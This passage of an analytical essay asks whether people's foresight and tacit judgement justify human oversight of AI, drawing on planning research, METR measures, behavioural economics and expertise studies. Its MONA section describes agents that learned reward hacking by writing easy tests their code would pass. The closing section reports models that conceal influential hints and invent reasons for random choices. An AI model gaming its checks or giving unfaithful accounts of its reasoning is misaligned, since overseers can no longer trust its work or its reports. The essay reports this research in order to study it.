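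Designers can easily make a system short-sighted by accident, because the discount applies per step and steps can be very short. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, a drone controller that makes ten decisions a second gives a reward one minute away only about 0.2% of its full weight, because that reward is 600 steps away and 0.99⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.002. A flat battery an hour away has almost no effect on its decisions. Designers can also leave a later effect out of the reward altogether, for instance by rewarding finding a person and forgetting to reward getting the drones home, and no discount factor will fix that.

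A search that stops too early produces similar behaviour for a different reason. Chess programs of the 1970s looked a fixed number of moves ahead, which led to what the computer scientist Hans Berliner called the horizon effect. For example, a program that looks six moves ahead may find that it cannot prevent the capture of its queen on the sixth move, but that giving up a pawn delays the capture to the seventh, beyond the range of its search. The program counts the queen as saved, gives up the pawn, and soon loses the queen as well. It already valued the queen correctly, so changing a discount factor would not have helped. Programmers dealt with the problem mainly by making programs search further in unsettled positions, such as those in the middle of an exchange of pieces.

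The same thing can happen with options A and B, even without discounting. A one-step search values B at 7 and picks A, while a two-step search values B at 12 and picks B.

Looking further ahead usually improves decisions, but looking one step further can make them worse. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives a small decision problem in which an agent that considers one step earns a total of 91 and an agent that considers two steps earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 along one path, and −1, 10 and −100 along the other, would have this effect. The first path is ahead after one step, behind after two and ahead again after three, so the one-step agent chooses correctly by luck, and only someone who considers all three steps has a sound reason for the right choice.

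The remaining cause is a measure that stops matching the goal. Suppose the drones' software maximises the area scanned per battery. At first this improves the search, because the drones stop wasting time on overlapping routes. Then the software starts flying the drones higher, where they scan more water. The score keeps rising even after the drones are too high for their cameras to pick out a head in the river.

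More foresight does not fix this fault, because a system that plans further ahead has more ways to raise the score, including some that take several steps, and some of these will not help the missing person. It therefore helps to know what a machine will use foresight for before adding it.

### Greedy choices and planned ones

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that agents built on language models are short-sighted because of how they choose actions. Wang and colleagues treat such an agent's reasoning as a step-wise greedy policy, in which the model scores the available actions at each step by how promising they look and takes the one with the highest score.

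They tested this on questions that an agent answers by walking through a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which links connect people, places and things. Take the question of which language people speak in the country where a film's director was born. The right path runs from the film to the director, then to a birthplace, a country and a language. But the film may also have a direct link labelled "language", which matches the wording of the question and leads to the wrong answer.

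Wang and colleagues removed most other sources of difficulty. Every question came with a piece of the graph that contained a correct path, the agent could see which links were available, and nothing happened at random. They changed only how the agent chose links. The single-step method took the link with the best score. Beam search kept the eight partial paths with the best total scores. Lookahead explored each link to a depth of two steps. Their own method, FLARE, simulated sixteen continuations before each decision, used a language model to score whole paths instead of single links, and revised the value of the first link based on those scores. It then took one step and planned again.

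The accuracy figures below are averages over four language models and two agent frameworks. The last two columns combine all three sets of questions.

| Method | ComplexWebQuestions | WebQSP | GrailQA | Chose a trap at the first step | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
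| Lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

A "myopic trap" is a first step that scores near the top but leads to much worse prospects than another available step. The single-step method chose a trap more than half the time and almost never recovered from its first error. Most of the damage happened at the first choice. The differences between the methods disappeared when Wang and colleagues forced every method to begin with a correct link, and all the methods failed when forced into a trap.

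Beam search fell into traps even more often than the single-step method, but it answered more questions correctly. It keeps several paths going, which gives it more chances to recover, but it ranks all of them by the same short-sighted scores.

Wang and colleagues also prove that greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. In their proof, action *a* scores higher than action *b* at the start, but nothing follows *a*, while a reward of *M* follows *b*. The greedy agent takes *a* and gets nothing, however large *M* is. Keeping more paths does not help in the worst case, because a beam that holds eight paths will drop the good one if nine worse paths outscore it. But an agent that looks just one step past its choice finds *M* and takes *b*.

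In the worst case, an agent that plans *k* steps ahead in a task of *H* steps misses at least (*H* − 1)/(*k* + 1), rounded down, rewards of the largest possible size. For example, an agent that looks three steps ahead in a 21-step task can miss five of these rewards. This is another case of the horizon effect, because each reward lies just beyond the point where the search stops.

These theorems are correct, but the one about greedy choice is weaker than it sounds. It describes the worst case for a given set of scores and assumes nothing about whether the scores contain information about the future. If each action's score equalled its true long-run value, the greedy choice would always be best. A strong chess player's first impression of a move, for example, already reflects much of what is likely to follow. The theorem's relevance to a particular language model depends on how much foresight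 the model's scores contain, which only experiments can settle.

The experiments used models that are weak by current standards. The default was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and the strongest in the accuracy comparison was GPT-4o, from the same year. Within that group, using a bigger model did not prevent short-sighted decisions. On ComplexWebQuestions, in one of the two frameworks, FLARE raised accuracy from 46.9% to 58.1% for the small Llama and from 58.2% to 73.6% for GPT-4o. But these models did not have the training that leading models now routinely get in working through long chains of reasoning before acting.

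A further result suggests that this training matters. Wang and colleagues tested agents on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation in which an agent moves around a home and some sensible-looking actions lead to dead ends. A standard prompted agent succeeded 61.3% of the time, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. A model that was trained with reinforcement learning and reasoned before acting reached 77.4% without a separate planner. The test had 200 tasks, so the gap between the last two scores is less than one task. The more interesting finding is that training gave the model itself almost as much foresight as FLARE provided, though Wang and colleagues correctly present FLARE as the best performer.

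The remedies in the study were planning software and extra training, and nobody tested whether a human supervisor would have spotted the traps. The study is therefore decent evidence that some machines make short-sighted choices, but not that they need people to correct this.

FLARE needs a way to simulate what each action will lead to. This is fairly easy for batteries and flight times, but much harder for where a frightened person will go after climbing out of a river. In that case, a rescuer's experience might be a better guide than sixteen bad simulations.

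### How far ahead current agents get

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. They estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

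The 27 hours measure how long the work takes a human, not how long the model takes or how far ahead it looks. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with agents that make early mistakes and never recover. Suppose that a 27-hour task involves one important decision every ten minutes, or 162 decisions, and that any of them could permanently ruin the result. To succeed half the time, an agent would have to limit fatal errors to about 0.4% of its decisions. The single-step agents in the knowledge-graph experiments were far less reliable than this.

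So current agents must either avoid most traps or get out of them. The horizon figure does not show which, and the difference matters for the argument about foresight. In software, an agent can run its code, see an error message, undo the last change and try something else. If it notices its mistakes quickly, it can finish a very long task without having foreseen much.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's account of how its earlier tasks differed from real work. Computers could score all of them automatically, few required the efficient use of a limited resource, and very few punished mistakes severely. These differences matter here because foresight is valuable when resources are scarce and mistakes have serious consequences, as when a drone cannot undo an hour of flying. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon transform work.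 That conclusion is too strong, because an agent that can complete a day's skilled work has a real ability, even if only where mistakes do little harm.

METR's November update added tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good evaluation involves foresight, since researchers must learn something from running it, but scoring arguments hardly does. Poor judgement and short-sightedness overlap, but a model can have either without the other.

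Figures from inside an AI company look less impressive than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The March figures were 23% and 13%. By METR's 50% standard, the agents' time horizon on these tasks would be a few hours at most. Everyday research is presumably messier than a benchmark, and its results are harder to check.

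The decline from 46% to 35% is also smaller than it would be if every hour of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake. In that case, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, and 46% would fall to about 21%. In March, 23% would have fallen to about 5%, but the actual figure was 13%. This is only suggestive, because the longer tasks may differ in kind from the shorter ones, but many failures seem to come from tasks that agents cannot do at any length, rather than from small early errors that build up. OpenAI's breakdown by type of work also suggests this, with success at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists experiment planning, which depends more directly on foresight, among the things agents still struggle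 with.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it applies to human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

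In the research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Relying on a first attempt sounds like the early commitment that Wang and colleagues describe, but it could equally be a failure of assessment. A writer who submits a first draft may be unable to foresee how readers will take it, or may just think it is good. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which supports the second explanation. A planning algorithm would not help much with poor assessment, because it needs somebody or something to judge which simulated future is best.

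These results suggest that people are still useful, at least for now, in research where quality is hard to measure. They are weaker evidence for the general claim that machines make short-sighted decisions.

### Whether people see further

The argument for human foresight also needs people to be good at it, and the evidence on that is mixed at best.

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked students how much money they would want later in place of 15 dollars now. The median answers were 20 dollars after a month, 50 dollars after a year and 100 dollars after ten years. With continuous compounding, these imply annual interest rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. The students were much more impatient over short delays than long ones, so no single discount factor fits all three answers.

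Economists call this pattern present bias, and often describe it with an extra number, β, that shrinks everything except the present:

*r*₀ + β(γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …)

With γ at 0.9 and β at 0.6, option B is now worth about 9.3, so the person takes A. But if they choose a week in advance, both options lie in the future, β shrinks them by the same factor, and B wins. The person sincerely plans to be patient, then changes their mind when the moment comes. A machine with a fixed discount factor never reverses its preference like this, however short-sighted it is.

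The strength of the bias is open to argument. Answers about money can mislead because people may doubt that the experimenter will pay them later. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger (2015) therefore had students divide tedious computer tasks between two dates, first in advance and then again when the earlier date arrived. The students put off more work when it was due that day. The estimated β was about 0.9 for work and closer to 1 for money. With a β of 0.9, B is worth about 13, which is still more than A. A bias of this size only changes decisions that were already fairly close.

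Present bias concerns people's own rewards and chores, so it may have little effect on a search coordinator's decision about where to send drones. It could have more effect on whether the coordinator checks a dull report now or later.

Researchers have also studied how people control a system that responds slowly, which is closer to a supervisor's job. In 1989 John Sterman, a management scientist at MIT, reported on a role-playing exercise called the beer distribution game. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they decide how much beer to order from the player above them, and an order takes several weeks to travel up the chain and bring beer back down. They pay for the stock they hold and pay twice as much for orders they can't fill. Customer demand changes only once, from four cases a week to eight.

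Sterman analysed eleven teams of four playing a beer distribution game. One small change in demand produced huge swings. Factory orders rose to an average peak of 32 cases a week, and then players were left with large surpluses of beer. The teams' costs averaged about ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings, which used only information available to each player.

The players' main error was that, on average, they took account of only about a third of the beer they had ordered but not yet received, so they ordered it again. Many afterwards blamed the customers, thinking that demand must have fluctuated wildly.

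The players could not talk to each other or see what customers were buying, and few had run a brewery. People with long experience of a particular system probably do better. Still, foresight is supposed to handle delays like the one in the game, and intelligent adults did far worse with it than a formula did. A coordinator makes the same mistake by sending two more drones to a distant stretch of river after hearing nothing from it for twenty minutes, just before the first drone reports.

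People often cope with their own short-sightedness, largely by deciding things in advance. Regulators require airliners to carry reserve fuel, so no pilot has to weigh a possible diversion against today's fuel bill. The coordinator could likewise decide before the search to always keep two drones charged for dusk. Software can follow that rule, so the person who had the foresight to set it doesn't need to be at the screen during the search.

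### A machine that borrows its foresight

Farquhar, Varma and their colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a training method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). It deliberately makes the machine short-sighted and relies on an overseer for foresight.

An agent in ordinary reinforcement learning learns to choose the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises the reward now plus the discounted rewards it can expect later:

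*r*(*s*, *a*) + E[γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

Under MONA, the second part disappears and the overseer's approval takes its place:

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward, and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing how the action turns out. The overseer could be a person or a model that stands in for one.

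Option A has an immediate reward of 10, and option B has an immediate reward of 2. The machine calculates only one step ahead, but if the overseer forecasts that B's later rewards are worth 12.2, the machine adds this to the 2 and picks B, with a total of 14.2. If the overseer underestimates the later rewards at 7, B's total is 9 and the machine picks A.

Reward hacking, in which an agent learns to raise its measured reward in ways its designers never intended, gets worse when the agent can plan further ahead. Some of these tricks take several steps that each look innocent, so an overseer may not notice them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore take away the agent's reason to set them up.

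In one experiment, the agent, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, receives a programming problem in plain English. In the first step, it writes ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. A second language model scores the tests for validity and correctness but, by design, not for how well they cover the problem. In the second step, the agent writes a program, and its reward depends on how many of its own tests the program passes.

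An agent can cheat here without writing any incorrect tests. One problem in the set is to write a program that determines whether a triangle is isosceles. If all ten tests describe isosceles triangles, a program that always answers "yes" passes them all.

Farquhar and colleagues trained agents ten times with each method, using the same scoring. They first had to instruct the model to be a bad programmer, because otherwise it was too good at these problems for training to make much difference. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, agents learned to write easy tests. They earned high measured reward, but their programs did badly on thorough tests that the agents never saw. The MONA agents earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on the thorough tests.

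In ordinary training, the reward for passing the tests also reinforces how the model wrote them, so writing easy tests leads to more reward. Under MONA, the only reward for the first step, writing the tests, is the score given to the tests themselves, so making them easy doesn't increase that reward.

The overseer in this experiment ignored coverage, which was what mattered, so approval can be imperfect and still do some good, which is encouraging. But the setting is artificial, with two steps and a model instructed to start badly. MONA also does nothing about tricks that fit into one step, such as writing a program that recognises the ten test inputs and prints the expected answers.

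An agent that relies on its overseer's foresight will not learn good strategies whose value the overseer cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The program's 37th move in the second game baffled the experts watching and at first looked like a blunder, but they later came to regard it as brilliant. An overseer asked to approve that move in advance would have rejected it, and Farquhar and colleagues think a MONA agent would find it difficult, if not impossible, to learn such a move.

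The agent can still do more than copy people. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each resulting position, the agent does at least as well as the expert, and it can do better. With perfect approval, it would be optimal. Recognising a good plan is also easier than coming up with one, so an overseer can approve moves they would never have thought of, as long as they can see why they are good.

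Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how well the reward captures the goal. Go has exact rules for who has won, so a strange move that wins is a good move even if nobody understands it, and relying on human foresight would only have made the system play worse. In most other work, a strange strategy with a high score could be a discovery or a flaw in the scoring, and people may be unable to tell which. If drones suddenly abandon the likeliest stretch of the river, the software may have found a better strategy, as with move 37, or just an easier way to scan a lot of water. Farquhar and colleagues intended their method for later systems with plans that people can no longer follow. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still catch and correct those systems' mistakes.

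## Why people cannot fully explain intuitive decisions

An overseer who approves or rejects a machine's plan often does so on intuition. The third argument for keeping people in the loop is that experts have skills they cannot put into words, so nobody can write those skills into a machine. This is partly true, but experts who cannot explain their skills are also harder to check.

### A false alarm in 1983

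Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when the computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. A satellite had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as a launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015).

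RFE/RL lists three reasons that Petrov gave later. Five missiles seemed oddly few for an American attack, he did not entirely trust the new detection system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also said, "I had a funny feeling in my gut."

A programmer could have turned any of the three reasons into a rule, such as "wait for the radar". Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that the Soviet leadership would have waited for radar confirmation anyway. If the three reasons fully explain Petrov's decision, a better program could have supplied nearly everything the decision required.

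However, the reasons Petrov gave do not fit his decision perfectly. According to Physics Today, he already had the hunch when the computer reported the other four missiles, so the number five cannot have produced it, although a single missile would have been even odder. The lack of radar confirmation was also weaker evidence than it sounds, because ground radar could detect a missile only well after launch and would have shown nothing in the first few minutes of a real attack. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he adds that the alert was suspiciously clear, because it had passed 28 or 29 checks and he doubted that this was possible.

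All these reasons may have mattered, but Petrov gave them years later, when he knew he had been right. Nobody can now tell which of them caused the feeling and which occurred to him afterwards. He put the odds that night at 50-50, so one correct call is not much evidence that his intuition was reliable.

### From cues to action

Michael Polanyi, who gave tacit knowledge its name, explained it in terms of attention. Someone who feels their way through a dark room with a stick attends to the furniture the stick touches, not to the pressure of the handle against their palm. They rely entirely on that pressure to locate the furniture, but would struggle to describe how it feels.

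Polanyi also worked out a rule for staying upright on a bicycle. For a given tilt, the rider should steer into a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not help a beginner much.

Polanyi thought people could sometimes share tacit knowledge with others. Witnesses who cannot describe a face can often build a likeness of it by picking from the police's collection of pictures of noses, mouths and chins. This lets them show others what the face looks like, even though they cannot say how they match a picture to their memory.

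In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues studied how fire commanders make decisions under pressure. They interviewed 26 commanders, who had 23 years of experience on average, and identified 156 points at which a commander had made a decision. In over 80% of these, the commander recognised the kind of situation and knew what to do. In fewer than 12% was there any sign of comparing options side by side. Klein's recognition-primed decision model describes the usual process:

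1. The commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke or how a floor feels underfoot.
2. The cues match a pattern familiar from earlier fires. With the pattern come expectations about what will happen next, a sense of which goals are realistic, and a typical action.
3. The commander imagines carrying out that action in this building. If it runs into trouble, the commander adjusts it or considers another.
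4. The commander acts on the first option that seems to work, and watches whether the expectations hold. If they fail, the commander reconsiders what kind of fire this is.

People can often report some of the third step because they are deliberately imagining something, but the match in the second step happens automatically, and they are aware only of the result.

In Klein's best-known case, a lieutenant led a crew into a house to fight what looked like a simple kitchen fire. Water had little effect on it, the living room was too hot, and the fire was strangely quiet. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards the floor they had been standing on collapsed, because the main fire was in a basement that none of them knew about. The lieutenant credited the decision to extrasensory perception. Klein attributed it to the heat, the quiet and the failure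 of the water, which did not match how a kitchen fire should behave.

This is a good explanation, but Klein got it by asking someone to reconstruct a decision from memory, which is a doubtful way to study a process that people cannot observe in themselves. Collecting memorable incidents also favours hunches that came true, because a lieutenant who evacuates a house that then stays up has no memorable incident to report. Some support comes from outside the interviews. Klein and others later found that the first move a chess player thought of was usually far better than a random legal move. How far to trust such recognition depends on what the person had a chance to learn from.

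### Stated reasons that are wrong

People who cannot see how they reached a decision usually give a reason for it anyway. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts that the shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and that none of them mentioned position. They talked about qualities such as the knit or the sheerness. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

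The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon objected that asking people "why" afterwards encourages them to guess, and that people report more accurately when they think aloud during a task. Another possible objection is that position may have changed how the stockings felt. If shoppers inspected them from left to right and the last pair really did feel softer, "it felt softer" was an honest account of part of the cause. Neither objection is much help to someone auditing an override, since auditors usually have to ask afterwards and want to know the whole cause.

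Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) say in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's paper became famous but did not lead to a sustained line of experiments. They proposed to fill the gap with choice blindness, a method they had introduced the year before in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005).

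In one experiment, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. On six trials, the experimenter handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of those six, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. Otherwise, they explained why they had chosen a face they had not chosen, and some praised features that their actual choice did not have. According to The Psychologist, the explanations for swapped and unswapped faces did not differ in emotion, detail or confidence.

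People also miss most swaps when they choose between texts. Wu had 50 people choose the better of two AI-written answers and then justify their choice, but in 200 cases secretly swapped the answers before the justification. Participants detected 9% of the swaps. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The replacement described Lucifer as a planet that is the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

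These experiments show that people can produce convincing reasons for a choice they never made, but not that reasons for real choices are usually false. Nobody recorded the participants' reasons before the swap, so there was nothing to compare the later ones with. Some participants may also have noticed the swap and not mentioned it. Wu cites measurements of pupil size that suggest some hidden awareness, and some of Wu's own participants who reported no swap still gave reasons that fitted their original answer. Strangers' faces also matter much less to a participant than a burning house does to a fire commander.

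Having to give reasons can also change the judgement. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler gave students five strawberry jams that expert tasters had ranked from best to poor. Among students who rated the jams without first listing reasons, the average correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.55. Among students who first listed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam, the average correlation was 0.11. Wilson and Schooler think that the second group came up with reasons that were easy to put into words and then adjusted their ratings to fit.

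The students were not experts, and jam is largely a matter of taste. A later study found that describing a wine made it harder for casual drinkers to recognise, but did not impair recognition among people trained to describe wine. The stronger claim that people choose better after a few minutes of distraction than after conscious thought failed in a 2015 replication with 399 participants. So there is no general case for deciding without thinking, but requiring supervisors to write a justification before intervening could make some interventions worse, especially those by supervisors with little practice at explaining such decisions.

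### Getting rules out of experts

The builders of expert systems were the first people to need experts' unspoken knowledge in large amounts. These programs of the 1970s and 1980s reasoned with hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. Engineers interviewed a specialist, wrote down the rules, ran them on cases and went back to ask about the mistakes.

Turning experts' knowledge into written rules worked very well for some tasks. MYCIN, a Stanford program for choosing antibiotics, had several hundred rules. In a test published in 1979, specialists assessed treatments for ten patients without knowing who or what had recommended them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with between 42.5% and 62.5% for each of five Stanford faculty members. This suggests that a program can match experts even if they can't put everything they know into words.

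Interviewing experts to extract their rules was slow, and the rules kept turning out to have exceptions. Edward Feigenbaum, a leader in expert systems, thought that experts had rules but had trouble recalling them. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart replied that experts no longer used rules at all. They argued that an engineer who pressed an expert for rules would get the ones taught to beginners, and that a program following those rules would perform like a competent beginner.

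In 1993 Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection, sometimes before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses could not explain how. When the researchers took them through particular cases in detail, the nurses described a range of cues, including some that were missing from the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. So people who say "I just knew" may be able to explain more if they are asked in the right way. But a list of cues doesn't capture the whole skill, because it doesn't include how pale a baby must be to cause concern or how the signs combine.

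### Telling a hunch from a prejudice

Suppose a drone in a river search flags someone on the bank as possibly the missing person, and the supervisor dismisses the alert because "it doesn't look right". The supervisor may have recognised a volunteer's walk, or may have thought the person looked homeless and assumed that nobody would be searching for them. Both thoughts could produce the same feeling, and the supervisor might sincerely give the same innocent explanation for either.

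This problem occurs in bank lending. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, quote a researcher's view that human credit checkers decide a great deal in the first few seconds. A well-groomed young applicant has a better chance of a loan than an unshaven one. A loan officer could attribute this preference to experience, and it would be hard to prove otherwise from a single decision.

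Wood and Rebera, who put great weight on trained intuition, suggest using institutional rules to check it. When a snap judgement departs far from the rules, the decision-maker has a reason to reconsider. This is a sensible way to identify decisions that need scrutiny, but it cannot show whether the rule or the judgement was right.

The more promising method is to ignore the explanations and look for patterns in many decisions. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 made-up CVs of varying strength, each with a randomly assigned name that was typically white or typically Black. Without asking any recruiter for a reason, they found that CVs with typically white names received about 50% more replies than those with typically Black names.

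Judging a supervisor's hunches by their track record takes many cases, and overrides may be rare. Someone tossing a coin would be right at least 13 times out of 20 about 13% of the time, so a supervisor with that record may just be lucky. The chance of getting at least 65 right out of 100 by coin toss is only about 0.2%, but some supervisors will never make 100 overrides in a career. Machines are easier to test because an auditor can run the same case through a program a thousand times, changing one detail each time, while a person would soon notice the repetition. When a supervisor makes a single unexplained override, a team may do well to obey a "stop" that would do little harm and investigate later, but it should not count the override as evidence of good judgement.

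### Learning a skill without the rules

Even if experts cannot state their rules, a machine may be able to learn from their decisions. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published a simple demonstration of this. He took the judgements of 29 clinicians who had used personality-test scores to decide whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that added up the scores, weighted to match that clinician's judgements as closely as possible.

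Most of Goldberg's formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula captured roughly how its clinician weighed the evidence but left out the clinician's tiredness and inconsistency. The clinicians did not have to explain their judgements, and the formulas contained no claim about how they actually thought.

AlphaGo used the same idea on a far larger scale. Its developers trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the player's next move 57% of the time. They then had it play against versions of itself and reinforced the moves that led to wins. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only to imitate people. The network had learned much of the players' intuition from their recorded moves, and training on the results of games corrected some of it.

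So a skill that people cannot explain can still be automated where there are enough good recorded decisions to learn from, although Wood and Rebera's claim about uncodifiable judgement assumes that it cannot. But many jobs lack such records, or the records leave out something essential. The lieutenant in the burning house felt heat that a helmet camera would not have captured. A network trained on past loan decisions will learn the loan officer's dislike of stubble along with any real skill. And nobody has a thousand missile warnings, half of them real, from which a machine could learn Petrov's job, though Petrov had little chance to learn it himself for the same reason.

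Imitation can also fail because small mistakes accumulate. A drone that copies an expert pilot may drift slightly off course, into a position that never came up in the pilot's recorded flights. It then makes a bigger mistake and drifts further. One remedy, from the researchers Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell, is to let the machine fly, show the expert the positions it gets into, and add the expert's decisions there to the training data. This works even when experts can't explain their decisions, because they only have to say what to do in each position.

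### Whether machines face a double standard

People accept unexplained judgement from experts but often object to it in machines. Zerilli and colleagues regard this as a double standard. A judge or an official usually explains a decision in a few sentences about what they believed and what they were trying to achieve. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of describing behaviour the intentional stance. Nobody expects the judge to describe what happened in their brain, and the stated reasons may not match the mental process that led to the decision.

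Some regulators want much more from machines. Zerilli and colleagues cite a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee. The committee considered it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, and accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but think people should get from a machine the kind of reasons they would get from an official.

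If an expert's record can justify trusting a judgement that the expert cannot explain, a machine's record could do the same. This is a difficulty for anyone who defends human control by appealing to tacit knowledge. Critics who reject a machine because it is opaque need to explain why opaque human judgement is more acceptable.

One answer is that people need to repair opaque machines. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, discuss the Lion Air crash of a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. In Dennett's terms, the stabilising software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. But an investigator needs to know that the software relied heavily on one sensor, which had malfunctioned. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that a machine is much easier to change than a brain, so its designers have more responsibility for how it works.

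This argument holds for investigating faults, but a refused loan applicant and a crash investigator need different things. The argument also works best for conventional software like Boeing's, which follows rules that engineers wrote. Engineers can know the whole design of a neural network and still not know why it rejected an application.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that machines may be as transparent as people but argues that their opacity is more dangerous. The hidden processes in human minds evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, so people know roughly what to expect from them. AI systems change quickly and are built from different data for different goals. They may produce new forms of discrimination and new ways of concealing it, whereas human officials will be prejudiced in familiar ways.

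Human supervisors have the advantage of familiarity, because their colleagues know that people get tired, take offence and dislike admitting mistakes. But this advantage is easy to overrate. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions better. People also aren't always more uniform than machines, since a thousand copies of one model are more alike than a thousand loan officers, at least until the next update.

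Another reply is that people can answer questions and bear the consequences of what they say. A coordinator who says they rejected a detection because of glare on the water has made a kind of commitment. If the coordinator accepts an identical detection in the same glare an hour later, colleagues will ask why. The stated reason may have been a guess about the first decision, but it can still guide the next one. Choice blindness offers some support for this. Wu notes that people who received the wrong face tended to stick with it in later choices, and that reversing people's stated political attitudes shifted how they intended to vote. This is also worrying, because a mistaken explanation can become a lasting policy.

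Responsibility does not necessarily require the machine to be transparent. An article on Verfassungsblog argues that keeping the existing standard for human explanations leaves a public agency fully responsible for its decisions, however it produced them, and lets people question the agency in ordinary language. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) bases the demand for transparency on the autonomy of the person affected. A secretive official can threaten that autonomy as easily as an algorithm can, so the same standard would apply to both.

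### How well AI models explain themselves

When Zerilli and colleagues wrote, machines could not give reasons in conversation. Language models now do so fluently, so researchers can test their explanations much as psychologists tested people's. An explanation is called plausible if it sounds right and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. The shoppers' remarks about the stockings were plausible but not faithful.

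Models also leave out what influenced them. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles, some with hints, to the model DeepSeek-R1. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models rationalise their answers even when nobody is trying to trick them, although models trained to reason before answering do it less.

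*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a close parallel to choice blindness. The researchers used random sampling to pick one of ten options, put that pick into the model's history, and asked for an explanation. The model gave reasons for the pick even though it was random. When the researchers supplied both a choice and a reason beforehand, the model reported that reason. A model can therefore report a real reason when there is one and make one up when there isn't, and the two explanations may look alike to the reader.

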